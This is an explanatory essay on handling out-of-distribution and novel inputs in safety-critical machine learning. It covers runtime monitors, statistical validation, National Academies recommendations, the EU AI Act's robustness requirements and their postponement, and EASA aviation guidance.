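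*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge unusual inputs by their effect on the whole robot. A delivery drone that mistakes one kind of bird for another may fly on safely, but failing to detect a pedestrian could be disastrous. The paper calls for monitors that use all of a robot's sensors to predict when its decisions will be poor, before a failure occurs.

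A monitor also needs evidence of its own. Cheng and colleagues say it requires even more rigour than the model, because it acts as the checker. They propose accepting an input only if it lies within the stated domain and the network is certain about it. Networks can be confidently wrong, so testers would check certainty by making small random changes to the input and seeing whether the answer stays the same. It may then be enough to show that the error rate on accepted inputs is below a limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, this takes about 30,000 accepted inputs without an error, and they must represent the inputs in deployment.

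That requirement is hardest to meet for anomalies. The National Academies call the idea of collecting novel inputs paradoxical, because once developers have them, they will usually want to train on them. Developers can hold some back from training and measure how many the monitor catches. They can also repeat this with different numbers of novel inputs in training and extrapolate the trend. Both methods assume that the novel inputs already collected are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

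Suppose one scene in 2,000 contains a new kind of anomaly and the model mishandles half of these scenes. In tests with held-back anomalies, the monitor misses 10%. If it also misses 10% of the new ones, independently of the model's errors, about one scene in 40,000 leads to an unflagged failure. If the model mishandles every scene in that 10%, the figure is one in 20,000. But if the monitor misses half of the new anomalies, and these are the ones the model mishandles, the figure is one in 4,000, the same as without a monitor.

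### What the National Academies ask for

The National Academies want developers to divide the deployment domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, instead of treating it as one fixed distribution. Each scenario would have its own accuracy target, stricter where errors do more harm. Each learned component would also output a calibrated uncertainty and have its own novelty detector.

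A separate team would write its own test requirements and collect its own data. The National Academies regard agreement between independent teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. The overlap between the teams' lists of scenarios can give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If one team lists 80 scenarios, another lists 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the second team has found 60% of the first team's scenarios. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are about 100. Together the teams have listed 92, so about eight are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

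The National Academies ask for an "outer loop" after deployment, in which people and software detect novelties, collect data on them, retrain the system and check it again. Under this approach, some anomalies will still reach the system before anyone has tested them, so a car or hospital that uses the system needs a fallback for the first encounter. Retraining can also create new errors.

According to the report, developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the domain. This is hard to reconcile with another of its findings, that the components' validity depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment, particularly for detecting novelty. Verified accuracy is achievable for scenarios that developers have listed and tested, but for the rest of the domain it is a research goal. The National Academies note that machine learning researchers have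 largely neglected resilience, meaning a system's ability to perform or recover under unexpected conditions.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15*, as it stood in April 2026, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must include the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in themselves or their environment, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The article also covers adversarial inputs.

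Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't specify which anomalies a provider must test. A single limit would hardly suit every use, but the wording leaves a lot to technical standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A provider could plausibly meet the duty to state accuracy by reporting accuracy on held-out data, which indicates almost nothing about performance on anomalies, although the separate duty of robustness should require more.

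These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain existing safety laws. A diagnostic model sold as a medical device would normally fall into the second group. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the requirements because a product's own safety law gives at least equal protection.

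If a type of system is on the market before the requirements take effect for it, they apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could discourage improvements, because a company that discovers a new anomaly might hesitate to retrain an older model if retraining counted as a significant change.

The Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for this in November 2025. In June 2026 it published a draft of the third issue of its AI guidance, which was open for comment for ten weeks. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second rule proposal would follow in 2026.

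In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) comes closer than Article 15 to addressing anomalies. It expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA also warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, because the people who are supposed to take over need training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.
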